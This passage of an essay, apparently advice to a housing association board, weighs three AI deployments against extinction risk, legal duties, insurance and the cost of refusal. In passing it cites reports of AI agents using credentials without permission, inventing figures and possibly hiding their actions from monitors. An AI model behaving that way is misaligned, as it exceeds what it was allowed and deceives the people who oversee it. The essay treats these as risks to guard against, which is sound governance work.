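If extinction comes, the association gets neither the gains nor the losses, so each option's ordinary value shrinks by *P*. Extinction would also subtract £160 trillion from the value of every option if *P* is 1%, and £3,200 trillion if it is 20%. This loss is the same whether the association refuses or deploys, so it cancels when the board compares the options, and the next table omits it.

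| Deployment and chance of extinction | Refuse | Deploy with safeguards | Deploy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0 | £0 | £12,000 | £5,000 |
| A, 1% | £0 | £11,880 | £4,950 |
| A, 20% | £0 | £9,600 | £4,000 |
| B, 0 | £0 | £12,000 | −£80,000 |
| B, 1% | £0 | £11,880 | −£79,200 |
| B, 20% | £0 | £9,600 | −£64,000 |
| C, 0 | £0 | £26,000 | −£10,000 |
| C, 1% | £0 | £25,740 | −£9,900 |
| C, 20% | £0 | £20,800 | −£8,000 |

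Deploying with safeguards ranks first in every row. Refusing ranks second for B and C, but for A even careless use is slightly better than refusing. Raising the chance of extinction from zero to 20% a year doesn't change these rankings. A risk-averse board could give the worst case extra weight, as *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) recommends in some form, but this would add the same weight to all three options.

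The ranking is much more sensitive to the ordinary figures. If a guarded C saved 20 minutes per invoice instead of 30, its value would fall from £26,000 to about £9,000. If its safeguards also cost twice as much as planned, refusing would be better.

A catastrophe that people survive does not fully cancel out, because it may harm the association more with C than without it. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down payment software across the country. If the yearly chance of this is 20%, refusal would become the better choice if reliance on C added more than £104,000 to the association's losses from the attack. At 1%, the added loss would have to exceed about £2.6 million. It should stay well below either figure if staff can still pay invoices by hand.

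Someone who thinks customers' money contributes a lot to the danger would object to the cancelling, because they believe refusal makes extinction slightly less likely. The enormous term would then differ between options. At £2 million a life, a guarded A stops being worthwhile once *c* exceeds about one in 1.3 trillion. The illustrative revenue calculation gave one in 4.7 million, far above that threshold, but a slope a million times gentler would put it below.

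People who accept a large *c* would also rank the deployments by how much each pays the developer. They might be willing to run C on a model that earned frontier developers nothing. They can also fairly point out that *P* and *c* may be connected, because if frontier AI posed no danger, paying for it could not add any. A higher *P* is then some reason to suspect a higher *c*, but we can't tell from it how much higher, and a suspicion is far too imprecise to settle which side of a one-in-a-trillion threshold *c* falls on.

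### What directors and trustees may take into account

British company directors must act in the way they believe in good faith is most likely to promote the company's success. Under the Companies Act 2006, they must also consider long-term consequences and the effect on the community, among other things. Charity trustees, who run many housing associations, must further the charity's purposes, look after its money and take reasonable care. These duties allow a board to discuss extinction but don't require it to adopt Hubinger's estimate.

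A charity that refused A purely on moral grounds would have a less certain legal basis for its decision. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the High Court allowed trustees to exclude investments that conflicted with their charities' purposes, even at some financial risk. It also told trustees to be careful about purely moral decisions, because supporters and beneficiaries may legitimately disagree. The case concerned investments by charities with environmental aims rather than software for a landlord, but tenants certainly disagree about AI. The board member would do better to argue that A is poor value or that the supplier is unreliable, if he can show either.

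English negligence law generally limits liability to kinds of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and a public warning can help to make a harm foreseeable. Warnings that AI may kill everyone do little to alert a landlord to the risk of a mistaken payment. The incident reports of summer 2026 are much more relevant because they describe agents using credentials without permission and inventing figures. A board that had read them could hardly claim that nobody imagined C exceeding its task.

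Foreseeing a harm does not by itself make a board negligent. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground lost her case because the chance of injury was so small, even though the club knew that balls occasionally went that far. A court would probably consider how likely and how serious the harm was, and how cheaply the association could have prevented it. By that standard, leaving B able to access secret addresses would be very hard to defend. Brief minutes recording which risks the board considered, and why it accepted those that remained, would help it more than a general statement about responsible AI.

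Anthropic has warned investors that adequate insurance may not exist, partly because insurers have no history with AI risks, CBS News reports. This matters to a customer who relies on the supplier's promise to pay for damage. The supplier could probably pay for a £5,000 mistake, but its promise might be worth very little after a catastrophe that brought claims from thousands of customers at once.

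The association should check its insurance policies before C makes a payment. A crime policy that covers theft by employees or outsiders may not cover a loss when software pays a fraudster and no employee was deceived. A cyber policy may cover a break-in but not damage to records by an agent using its own valid login. British law requires a business to give its insurer a fair presentation of the risk when it takes out or renews a policy, so the association should describe C to its insurer and get the answer about cover in writing. If the insurer refuses to cover C, the association would have to bear every loss itself, though the refusal would not prove that C is dangerous.

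### What refusal costs

On the invented figures, a landlord that refuses all three deployments gives up £50,000 a year, enough to pay for 250 small repairs at £200 each. A real landlord might not gain that much from deploying them.

There is decent evidence that drafting assistants save time. In a 2023 experiment, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks. Those with access to ChatGPT finished about 40% faster, and graders rated their work 18% better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and that less experienced staff gained most. Models have improved a lot since both studies. But Noy and Zhang's participants did not have to look up a tenant's repair history before they wrote. In the support study, a person still sent every answer, so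 that study is better evidence for A than for B.

A also has to save enough staff time to cover its subscription, about £110,000 a year for 400 seats. At £20 an hour, that means 18 minutes a week for each member of staff. If A cuts writing time by 40%, only staff who would otherwise spend at least 45 minutes a week writing letters would save that much. Housing officers easily meet that threshold but caretakers don't, so buying fewer seats would probably improve A's value more than further debate about extinction would.

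Businesses also hear that they are moving too slowly. In *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Ryan McManus, who heads the New York chapter of an association of company directors, warns that competitors will not wait for cautious companies. But he advises boards on AI for a living, and he offers no measurement of what slow companies have lost. A housing association also has less to fear from competitors, since its tenants can't easily move to another landlord.

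His best example supports caution. Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers. The results were disappointing, and Ford rehired experienced engineers to train the systems. Quality then improved, and Ford returned to the top of an industry ranking. Ford might have avoided this setback if it had kept its engineers while it tried the cameras.

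Delaying C costs much less than refusing it. The ten-week trial postpones savings of about £5,000. Refusing C for three years would forgo £78,000, a high price for avoiding a risk that the association could mostly have removed by capping an account.

### Events that should reopen the decision

The board should write down now what would make it reconsider C, because it will be reluctant to stop C once staff depend on it. AI developers have themselves found it hard to keep to limits they set in advance. The Business Times reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for when their models would require caution and then moved them as competition grew.

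Apart from the changes that already send C back to proposing payments under its safety case, these events should put a deployment back on the agenda:

- An agent with permissions like C's causes serious loss at an ordinary customer, with the usual safeguards on. Most of the published incidents so far happened during developers' own tests or training.
- Outside evaluators report that the supplier's model hides its actions from the people monitoring it, or the supplier stops giving them access.
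- Someone produces a credible estimate of how customers' spending affects the danger, or enough organisations join a refusal to affect a developer's plans. Either would give the board its first real evidence about *c*, and A would then need as much scrutiny as C.
- A regulator restricts the model, or the association's insurer withdraws cover.
- Someone proposes to widen what a deployment can do, for example by raising C's payment limit or letting B change records.
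- The last person who can pay invoices by hand hands in their notice.

The board should also reconsider its decisions when there is good news. If B goes a year without disclosing anything it shouldn't, even though testers have tried hard to make it, the board might let it answer more kinds of enquiry. The board should not reconsider because of a new estimate of the chance of extinction, higher or lower, unless the estimate comes with evidence that the association's own choice affects that chance.
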